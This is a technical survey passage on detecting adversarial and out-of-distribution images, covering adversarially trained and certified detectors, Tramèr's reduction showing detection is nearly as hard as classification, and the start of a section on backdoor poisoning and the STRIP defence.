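The detectors described so far measure something that happens to differ between normal and attacked inputs, and attackers who knew the measure could usually remove the difference. A defender can instead train a network so that the difference remains under attack. At each training step, a simulated attacker searches for the altered image that best evades the current network, and the defender updates the network to handle that image.

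Retraining a logit detector 25 times on attacks that had evaded it did not work, but the detector's only input was the logits of a fixed network. The methods below create new attacks at every training step, and most also change the network that processes the pixels.

### Teaching confidence to fall

Ordinary adversarial training rewards a network for giving the correct label with high confidence to every altered image within the budget. It sets no target for larger changes or other norms, and attackers often succeed just outside the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed to train for low confidence on attacked images instead, so that a threshold on the MSP can reject them. Their method, CCAT, treats half of the images in each training batch as follows:

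1. Find the change δ within the budget ε that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
2. Compute λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ, which is 1 for an unaltered image and 0 at the edge of the budget.
3. Train the network to give each of the K classes a probability of (1 − λ)/K, plus a further λ for the correct class.

The other half of the batch keeps its original images and labels. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the target probability of the correct class falls steeply as the change to the image grows. With ten classes, it is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 after a change of a tenth of the budget, and 0.101 after a change of half the budget, which is almost the same as the target for every other class.

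They expected this behaviour to extend beyond the training budget because equal probabilities, unlike a confident label, are a sensible output anywhere. CCAT should also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Suppose two training points lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. Adversarial training requires two confident labels at the same place, so even the best possible classifier gets the rarer point wrong. CCAT requires equal probabilities there for the altered image, which leaves the genuine label as the most likely one.

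To test CCAT, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified normal images. They ran seven attacks on every test image and kept the altered version with the highest confidence. Most of the attacks were designed to maximise the confidence in a wrong class. The table gives the percentage error rate after rejection, which is close to the joint success rate because the detector accepts most unaltered images.

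| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1, 24 (sum of all changes) | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training against the L2 and L1 attacks, which neither method had used in training. But on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse against the attack it had trained on, and both methods failed almost completely when the attacker doubled the perturbation budget used in training. Detectors based on fixed feature statistics did worse still. Under the L∞ attack of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 94.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 99.0% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

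The true error rates of CCAT are probably higher than the measured ones. On house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, while combining the best results from all 84 runs produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. The gap is probably larger for CCAT because it makes the confidence almost flat over much of the budget, so the gradient gives attacks little direction. The best single run against CCAT missed about 40% of the known successes, and other attacks may find more.

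Later tests support this suspicion. Pang, Zhang and colleagues, whose own method comes next, attacked CCAT on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images and measured accuracy on the images that the detector accepted. CCAT's accuracy was 51.7% under 100 steps of PGD but 34.2% under an attack that tries several target classes. An adversarially trained network with a plain MSP threshold had 53.7% accuracy under the second attack. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

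Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested CCAT on handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.4. They found an error rate of 24.5%, about twice the 11.9% that Stutz and colleagues had reported at that budget, though the two measures differ slightly. They also found that, for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make the detector reject the image, a problem that neither measure counts.

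The training teaches the network to lose confidence when someone alters an image, so an attacker can easily cause false alarms, even on slightly altered images that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that needs human help whenever it rejects a speed-limit sign. They propose penalising a detector for such rejections, most heavily when the image is unaltered and less as the change grows. Their method, CPR, reduced the total loss from errors and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

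### Estimating whether the prediction is right

An adversarially trained network classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a detector that rejects every altered image discards many correct predictions. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore set out to reject wrong predictions, whatever their cause.

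The method starts from the true confidence, the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9 and the prediction is right, the true confidence is also 0.9. If the prediction is wrong, the true confidence is at most 0.1, because the probabilities sum to one. So among images with an MSP above 0.5, the true confidence is above 0.5 for every correct prediction and below 0.5 for every wrong one.

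Nobody can compute the true confidence without knowing the correct label, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate it. This network reads the classifier's last features and outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1. The product is the rectified confidence:

R(x) = MSP(x) · A(x)

Training on attacked images pushes R(x) towards the true confidence. The ideal correction A*(x) is the true confidence divided by the MSP, and A*(x) equals 1 when the prediction is right.

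Pang and colleagues prove that an imperfect estimate can be enough. If A(x) is within ξ/2 of the ideal correction, and the detector first rejects every image with an MSP of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, then R(x) is above 0.5 for every remaining correct prediction and below 0.5 for every remaining wrong one. With ξ = 0.2, the MSP has to be above about 0.56 and A(x) may be off by up to 0.1. For an image with an MSP of 0.9, R(x) is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the ideal correction is at most 0.11, so R(x) is at most 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.19.

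The proof depends on the correction being accurate for the image, and an attacker can look for images where it is not. The correction also uses the same features as the classifier, so the same change may cause errors in both. Pang and colleagues argue that an accurate correction should be easier to learn than a robust classifier. They calculate that learning it with ξ = 0.1 resembles a 20-class classification task, and they expect 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images to meet the proof's accuracy condition. That estimate applies to images distributed similarly to the training data, not to images that an attacker has chosen to violate the condition.

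In practice, the learned estimate achieved very little of the possible benefit. Under ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy on accepted images of 57.2% when thresholding MSP and 58.4% when thresholding the rectified confidence. Thresholding the true confidence would have given 88.8%. These tests did not include the MSP threshold that the proof requires. Against a 100-step PGD attack with a budget twice as large as in training, the rectified confidence gave 35.3% and MSP gave 34.8%.

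Pang and colleagues also tried five attack objectives that included the rectified confidence or its training loss, each with 500 steps and ten restarts. They report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In another test, they measured the smallest L2 change that both fooled the classifier and raised the detector's score above the median for training images. The change was 3.28 for the rectified confidence and 2.42 for the energy score, compared with about 0.86 for fooling the classifier alone. A real attacker would need a smaller change, since a practical threshold lies far below the median.

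The method had an accuracy of 84.3% on accepted images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on classifiers, but this figure greatly overstates its robustness. AutoAttack does not target the detector, and it returns the original image whenever it fails. The result therefore mixes successful attacks with unaltered images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

### A separate verifier

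A defender may not want to retrain a classifier that is already in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and has the same classes.

Before training the verifier, they build an activation signature for each class. They record activations in late layers of the classifier for normal images and for images that an attacker has altered so that the classifier wrongly assigns them to each class. For every class, they select up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from attacked images. The signature consists of each selected activation's typical value and normal spread. An image resembles a class if these activations are close to the class's typical values and further from those of other classes.

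This is a statistical description of normal behaviour like those in earlier detectors, but the deployed system never checks it. It serves only to make the training attacks harder. For an image x with true class y, the simulated attacker picks a wrong class r and looks for an altered image u within 8/255 that minimises

L_f(u, r) − L_g(u, y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

Here L_f is the classifier's loss and L_g is the verifier's. The first term makes the classifier predict r. The second makes the verifier lose the true class. G is a penalty that grows as the classifier's activations depart from the signature of class r, so minimising it disguises the attack. The attacker takes seven steps of PGD, and the verifier then updates its weights to reduce

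L_g(x, y) + 1.5 · L_g(u, y) + 0.5 · KL( f(x) ‖ g(x) )

This trains the verifier to give the correct label to both the original and the altered image. The last term keeps the verifier's outputs close to the classifier's on normal data by penalising the KL divergence between them on the original image.

In use, the classifier predicts a class ŷ, and the detector computes a score from the probability that the verifier gives to the same class:

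A(x) = 1 − g_ŷ(x)

Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of held-out normal images with that prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, so the score is 0.8. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.7, the detector rejects the image. The threshold for "truck" might be 0.4, because the verifier usually gives "truck" a high probability on normal truck images. A single threshold for all classes would reject too many cats and too few trucks.

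Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector with 80 steps of PGD that targeted both the classifier and that detector's own score. The table gives their bypass rates, the percentage of successful targeted attacks that the detector accepted, for a budget of 8/255. STL-10 is a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes, and the "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance leaves out correlations between features.

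| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| MSP | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Energy | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

The verifier stops over 40% of attacks that evade the other detectors almost every time, but more than half still get through. The bypass rate excludes attacks that failed to produce the target class. At least 96.4% of attempts produced it, so including the failures would barely lower the rate. An untargeted attacker, who accepts any wrong class, could do better.

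The comparison also favours the verifier, because it was trained on attacks and the classifier that produced the other scores was not. A threshold on the MSP of an adversarially trained network would be a fairer baseline.

The detector's resistance comes from training on adaptive attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing these attacks from training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, no better than MSP. Removing only the signatures, which describe normal activations statistically, lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%, possibly because the signature term uses part of the attack's seven steps to imitate activations in the classifier, which the verifier never uses. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on normal images.

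The verifier resists only the kind of change it was trained on. Two other attack algorithms with the same L∞ limit had bypass rates of 57.5% and 57.1% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as PGD's. With an attack limited to an L2 change of 3, the rate was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10.

Image size may explain this difference. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 1.74, so a limit of 3 allows much larger changes than any in training. An STL-10 image has nine times as many values. If the network receives it at full size, the same change has an L2 norm of 5.2, and a limit of 3 is well within the range the verifier trained on. The failure on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due as much to the larger attack as to the different norm.

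*Learning to Verify* is very recent, and its own designers ran all of these tests. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed such tests by their designers, so the 57.2% bypass rate should be treated as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Attacks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) images face both overconfidence attacks, which disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones, and underconfidence attacks, which do the reverse. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, train one network to resist both. (Other researchers have sought provable limits on the confidence of unfamiliar images.)

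Their method builds on outlier exposure, in which the defender also trains on a collection of unfamiliar images and teaches the network to give every class the same probability on them. For a familiar image x with label y, the HALO loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) + γ · CE( f(x + 2δ), ỹ )

and for an unfamiliar training image x′ it is

KL( f(x′) ‖ uniform ) + β · max KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x′ + δ) )

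CE is the usual classification loss, and each maximum is over all changes within the budget. The first term in each line trains the model to give unaltered images a confident label if they are familiar and equal probabilities if they are not. The terms with β keep these outputs stable under attack. As training proceeds, the attacks come to push familiar images towards high entropy and unfamiliar ones towards low entropy, which are the two attacks the detector will face.

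The γ term limits the drop in accuracy. It doubles the attacker's change to an image and uses ỹ as the label for the result, where ỹ is the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts after the original, undoubled change. This discourages the network from keeping the same label when a change is far larger than the attacker's budget. The default settings are β = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the loss on unfamiliar images is given double weight.

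The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged here over the six unfamiliar datasets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested. The attacks used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. ATOM is an earlier method that trains on attacked unfamiliar images, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training for classifiers.

| Method | Attacks in training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
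|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | none | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | on unfamiliar images | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | on familiar images | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| HALO | on both | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Outlier exposure works very well without an attack, but under attack it ranks nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. ATOM's training protects it against attacks in only one direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the same in a two-dimensional example, where a network trained on attacks in one direction remained vulnerable to attacks in the other. TRADES is a partial exception, because it resisted attacks on unfamiliar images about as well as attacks on familiar ones, despite being trained on no unfamiliar images. However, its AUROC without an attack was poor.

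HALO is the best of the four under every attack, but an AUROC of 0.618 is not far above chance. HALO's resistance does not seem to be due to a weak attack, since raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 120 hardly changed the AUROCs, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective than PGD.

The gains also depend on the data. With German traffic signs as the familiar images and pictures of textures as the unfamiliar ones, HALO's AUROC was 0.998 without an attack and 0.943 when an attacker altered both groups. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its average AUROC was 0.77 without an attack, 0.52 when the attacker altered either group, and 0.30 when both were altered.

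The number of classes explains only a small part of this. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on 25 of the 100 classes, the AUROC with both groups under attack rose from 0.30 to 0.36. They suggest that the scale or variety of the data may matter more, but they do not establish the cause.

### The cost in accuracy

Training against attacks usually makes a network less accurate on normal images. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 classified 95.4% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 82.7% after adversarial training. HALO reached 84.2% with the same type of network. HALO's accuracy was only 60.5% on CIFAR-100, where its detector was near or below chance under attack.

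CCAT loses less accuracy than adversarial training because it does not require a correct label on every altered image. Without rejecting anything, it misclassified 10.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training. Its drawback is that even a small change to an image can trigger a rejection.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays at 93.0%. Their verifier is only 85.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its mistakes cause false alarms instead of wrong labels, and the thresholds limit false alarms to 5.6% of normal images. The defender also has to run two networks on every input and set aside 30% of the training data to choose the verifier and its thresholds.

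A defender could try to cover more attacks by training on several norms at once, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest for future work. Stutz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, its error rate after rejection was 88.5%. That is lower than the 98.4% for training on L∞ attacks alone, but much higher than CCAT's 52.2%. The network also misclassified 18.4% of normal images.

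## Can resistance be proved, and is detecting attacks easier than classifying correctly?

The error rates of trained detectors hold only for the attacks that researchers tried. A certificate avoids this problem. It is a mathematical proof that no change to an input within the budget ε can push its score past the detector's threshold, whatever method the attacker uses. (Conformal tests prove something else, a limit on false alarms for normal inputs.)

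### Bounding how far a score can move

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. An attacker who can change the input by at most ε can therefore move the score by at most L · ε.

Suppose a detector accepts inputs with a score of 3 or more. If L is 2 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can raise any score by at most 1. An unfamiliar image with a score of 1.8 can reach 2.8 at most, so the detector will reject every altered version of it within the budget. An image with a score of 2.4 might reach 3.4, so it gets no certificate. An attack on it may still be impossible, because its score may rise by less than the maximum of 1.

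A useless detector can also have a certificate. If it gives every input a score of 0, then L is 0 and no attack can succeed, but the detector also rejects all normal inputs. A certificate therefore means little without the false-positive rate (FPR).

A useful L is hard to find for an ordinary deep network. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid bound, but the bound is usually too large to certify anything.

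Interval bounds are an alternative. The defender works out the range of values each pixel can take under attack, then the range of each value in the next layer, and so on up to the score. Suppose two pixels both equal 0.5 and the attacker can change each by 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Let the score be a + 3b, where a is the sum of the pixels and b is the first minus the second, or 0 if that is negative. Then a is at most 1.2 and b is at most 0.2, so the computed bound on the score is 1.8. The true maximum is 1.6, because a and b cannot both be at their highest. If an attack succeeds only when the score exceeds 1.7, the defender cannot certify this input, even though no attack on it exists.

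This slack grows from layer to layer, so defenders usually have to train the network to keep its intervals narrow. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) and Meinke and colleagues (2022) used interval bounds to limit the confidence an attacker can produce on unfamiliar images.

Randomised smoothing works with any network. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averages their scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the average is s̄(x), then for every x′ within an L2 distance of ε,

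s̄(x′) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s̄(x)) + ε/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.25 and an average score of 0.2, an attacker can reach at most 0.33 with a budget of 0.1, 0.56 with 0.25 and 0.88 with 0.5. Kumar and colleagues (2020) used smoothing to certify confidence in this way. More noise makes the bound tighter but hides more of the image from the network.

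In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a smoothing detector that rejects an image if the smoothed classifier's label might change within a distance of ε. It used 512 noisy copies per image and took 3.8 seconds for each ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of only 0.1, it flagged 53% of attacked images and 60% of normal ones. Training the network on noisy images reduced the false alarms to 21%, but the detector then flagged only 48% of attacks. The detector can miss attacks despite its certificate because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier's labels, whereas these attacks fooled the original network.

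### A provable threshold on the logit margin

Certificates for unfamiliar images start from a score below the threshold, but a normal image starts above it. The defender therefore has to prove that an attacker who changes a normal image's label must also lower its score. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the logit margin, q.

Let L now limit the change in the whole list of logits, measured by its L2 length. Suppose the network labels the original image x "cat" and the attacked image x̂ "dog". At x, the "cat" logit leads the "dog" logit by at least q(x), and at x̂ "dog" leads "cat" by at least q(x̂). The difference between these two logits has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂). By the inequality that Kalita and Singh used for consistency scores, it can change by at most √2 times the length of the whole change, so

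q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.71. If the original margin is 0.3, the attacked image has a margin of at most 0.41. If the original margin is 0.8, no attack within the budget can change the label.

The defender does not know the original margin, which could be 0, and so has to reject every image with a margin of √2 · L · ε or less. Although this is an ordinary threshold on a confidence score, it catches every successful attack within the budget, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The proof assumes only that L is valid for the network.

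But the rule has a high FPR, because many normal images also have small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have an L of 1. The rule rejected 10.5% of normal images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. The common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a larger L2 change than any of these budgets.

They compare this with a rule based on SortNet's own certificate, which rejected 59% of normal images at a budget of 0.3. The certificate gives each image a radius of q / (√2 · L), within which its label cannot change, and the rule rejects the image if the radius is below ε. Rearranging this inequality gives the margin rule. With the same margins and constants, the two rules would reject the same images, so the theorem cannot explain the lower FPR. The paper's discussion gives the fully certified detector an FPR of 35% to 41% at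 a budget of 0.5, but its results table gives 58.5%. The lower figures belong to two approximate versions with weaker guarantees.

### Replacing the constant with a search

The approximate versions work on ordinary networks by estimating L separately for each image z. The simpler one attacks the image itself, taking up to ten gradient steps within a distance of ε and stopping if the label changes. Let z′ be the image it ends on, and let q(z′) be the lead that z's predicted class still has there, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The estimate is

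L′ = [ q(z) − q(z′) ] / (√2 · ε)

and the detector flags the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

Substituting the estimate turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector flags an image when its own short attack changes the label or brings it to a tie. This is sensible because, if an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image and has a different label. A complete search would therefore always find a point with another label, but ten gradient steps may not.

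The test also flags every normal image whose label the search can change, which on an ordinary network means most normal images at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network, it flagged 29.5% of normal images at an L2 budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. With an adversarially trained network, it flagged 29.8% at 0.5, with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 98.4%. For L∞ attacks on the ordinary network, the other approximate version flagged 90.5% of normal images at a budget of just 2/255.

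Zhang and colleagues report that their detectors rejected every attack within the budget on this VGG16 network, and that 62% to 82% of the attacks were also formally certified. An attack counts as certified if L′ is at least

[ q(x) + q(x̂) ] / ( √2 · ‖x̂ − x‖ )

The condition depends on the original image x. Researchers can check it in an experiment, but a deployed detector has no access to x, so it cannot determine which of its decisions have a certificate.

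They also ran an adaptive attack that took 100 steps to maximise the wrong class's margin. On CIFAR-10 the detectors still caught everything. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.3, the attack changed 33.6% of predictions and the simpler detector flagged 91.6% of those, for a joint success rate of 2.8%. The certified share was much less stable. For the simpler detector on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, it fell from 76% to 9%, although a more thorough search raised it to 98%.

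To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image from which the defender's short search fails to change the label, perhaps because the gradients there point in unhelpful directions. A large margin makes that failure more likely, but this attack does not directly target the search, which is the detector's weakest part. An attack that did could work better.

### Comparing neighbourhoods in two spaces

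In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) look up an image's nearest neighbours twice, once using the network's features and once using pixels rounded to prime numbers. The rounding, called prime quantisation, multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drops the decimals and moves to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With k = 2, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

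They expect an attack to move the features a long way but the rounded pixels very little, so that the two neighbourhoods no longer match. They measure this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance, which pairs up the points of the two neighbourhoods so that the distances inside one resemble the distances inside the other as closely as possible, then averages the squared differences that remain. A trained classifier then decides based on six measurements of mismatch.

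The theory consists of two bounds. For a normal image with K neighbours in each space,

GW² ≤ 4 · (1 − 1/K) · (U_Z + U_P)²

where U_Z and U_P are upper limits on the distance to the furthest neighbour in the feature space and the rounded space. For an attacked image, split the neighbours in the feature space into a nearer half and a further half. Let γ be the gap between the two halves in their distance from the image, and let D be the largest distance between any two neighbours in the rounded space. Then

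GW² ≥ ½ · (γ − D)²

if γ is larger than D, and otherwise the bound is 0. Both bounds hold with high probability under assumptions about how the features are distributed and how far an attack moves them.

The main theorem states that the GW² values of the normal and the attacked image differ by at least τ, the gap between the range of possible values for normal images and the range for attacked ones. If the ranges overlap, τ is 0. If τ is positive, a threshold can separate normal images from attacked ones. But the theorem does not prove that τ is positive, and when τ is 0 it does not guarantee any difference between the two values.

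This condition is hard to meet. With ten neighbours, the attacked range lies above the normal one only if γ − D is more than about 2.7 times U_Z + U_P. If the attacked image keeps its original neighbours in the feature space, γ cannot exceed 2 · U_Z, so the condition is never met. Kaul and colleagues assume unchanged neighbours elsewhere in their proofs, when they bound the size of an attacked neighbourhood.

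They also state that τ grows with ε². However, they assume only an upper limit on how far an attack moves the features, and the explicit lower bound they derive from this assumption gets weaker as ε grows. These results do not rule out an attack that changes the label while keeping the two neighbourhoods similar, as a certificate would have to.

The rounding gives little protection. With k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding changes a pixel by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one brightness step. An attack usually changes some of the primes, but the defender has no original image to compare them with.

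Kaul and colleagues tested the detector against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the design but not the secret bits and tried to keep the two neighbourhoods consistent over the possible values of those bits. The detector caught 84% to 90% of these attacks on three datasets, compared with about 98% accuracy against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. An attacker who had learned the bits could do better. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for this detector is still mainly experimental.

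### Turning a detector into a classifier

The certified margin rule rejects many normal images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect such problems. He proves that a robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier, and robust classifiers are known to be hard to build.

In his definition, a system with a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From such a system, he builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image x̂, it works as follows:

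1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, output the label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

This classifier is correct on every altered version of x within ε/2. Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct by assumption. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted point within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is one. Any point x′ that the search finds is at most ε from x, because x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The detector accepts only correctly labelled points within that distance, so x′ is correctly labelled.

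The argument applies to each image separately, so if the detector is robust on 80% of images at distance ε, the classifier is robust on at least 80% of images at distance ε/2.

An example on a number line shows why the distance halves. The original image, a cat, is at 0, and ε is 2. The detector accepts points between −0.5 and 0.5 as "cat", accepts points beyond 2.1 as "dog", and rejects everything else.

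- An attacker moves the image to 0.9, and the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9. The only accepted points there lie between −0.1 and 0.5, and all of them have the label "cat".
- An attacker moves the image to 1.3, which is further than ε/2. The search now runs from 0.3 to 2.3 and includes accepted points of both classes, so the classifier may answer "dog".

Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

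Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose an attacked image x̂ within ε of x passed this test with the wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong label, including the midpoint of x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always correct, so this is impossible.

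Zhang and colleagues' detector runs a short version of this search over the full distance ε. With a complete search over ε/2, it would reject fewer normal images, and every normal image it accepted would still be safe up to ε. But it could miss attacks that start from an image it would have rejected.

### What published claims imply

The reduction can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. For 14 published detectors, Tramèr used each paper's own results to estimate the share of images on which the system was robust. If a paper gave only detection rates, he subtracted the FPR, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared each estimate with the result for the best known classifier at half the budget. The table shows seven of the 14 detectors.

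| Detector | Data and budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
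| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr considers it more likely that the tests were too weak. In one extreme case, a detector for MNIST reported good results against L2 changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

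Most of these papers tested fixed attacks that ignored the detector, but Tramèr reads their results as claims about every attack within the budget. A paper that claims only to catch those fixed attacks does not imply a breakthrough. Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works, either. Adaptive attacks broke the odds test of Roth and colleagues, which was one of the two detectors that passed.

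Certified systems allow a cleaner comparison because their accuracy figures are proven. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified system with a detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. With the option to reject, the system therefore tolerated roughly twice the perturbation at similar accuracy, as the theorem suggests. But at 8/255, rejection raised certified accuracy only from 33% to 37%.

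### Limits of the reduction

Nobody can run the constructed classifier in practice, because its second step has to search every point around an image, and no known method can do this reliably for a neural network. A robust detector therefore implies only a robust classifier that is far too slow to use, and such a classifier might be easier to build than a fast one.

Tramèr doubts that detecting attacks is easier than classifying correctly. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and he cites evidence that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones. He presents this as a reason for scepticism, not a proof, and leaves open whether extra computation at prediction time could help.

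The theorem's proof also requires a measure of attack size that obeys the triangle inequality, because it adds two distances of ε/2. The L∞ and L2 norms obey it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, which counts the neighbouring pixels the attacker has altered, does not.

Finally, the reduction covers only attacks that make the classifier wrong within a perturbation budget. A disguised unfamiliar image has no correct label to recover, and attacks on calibration don't change the predicted label, so the theorem does not limit how well a detector could handle either kind of attack.

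## What if the attacker shapes the scores by poisoning the training data?

The attacks described so far alter inputs to networks that the defender has trained on clean data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also inserts altered examples into the training data. The simplest version, BadNets, adds a small pattern, such as a white square in one corner, to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise.

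### Why triggered images get abnormal scores

*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) explains why such a backdoor is often easy to detect. A poisoned image looks almost the same as the original but has a different label. Only the trigger accounts for the new label, so the network learns to rely on it heavily. An attacker who poisons about 1% of the training images can usually make the network assign the target label to almost every triggered image, with close to 100% confidence.

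High confidence alone does not expose the trigger, because many clean images also reach 100%. Defenders therefore change the image or the network and check whether the confidence stays high. They flag an image if its scores change too little, whereas the odds test flags an image if its logits change too much under noise.

STRIP, a detector from 2019, blends an input image separately with several clean images and averages the entropy of the resulting predictions. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. A blend of a dog and a truck usually confuses the network, so the entropy is high. If the dog picture carries a strong trigger, the network still gives every blend the target label with high confidence, and the entropy stays low. The defender computes the average entropy for clean images and flags any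 input whose average is far below the usual values.

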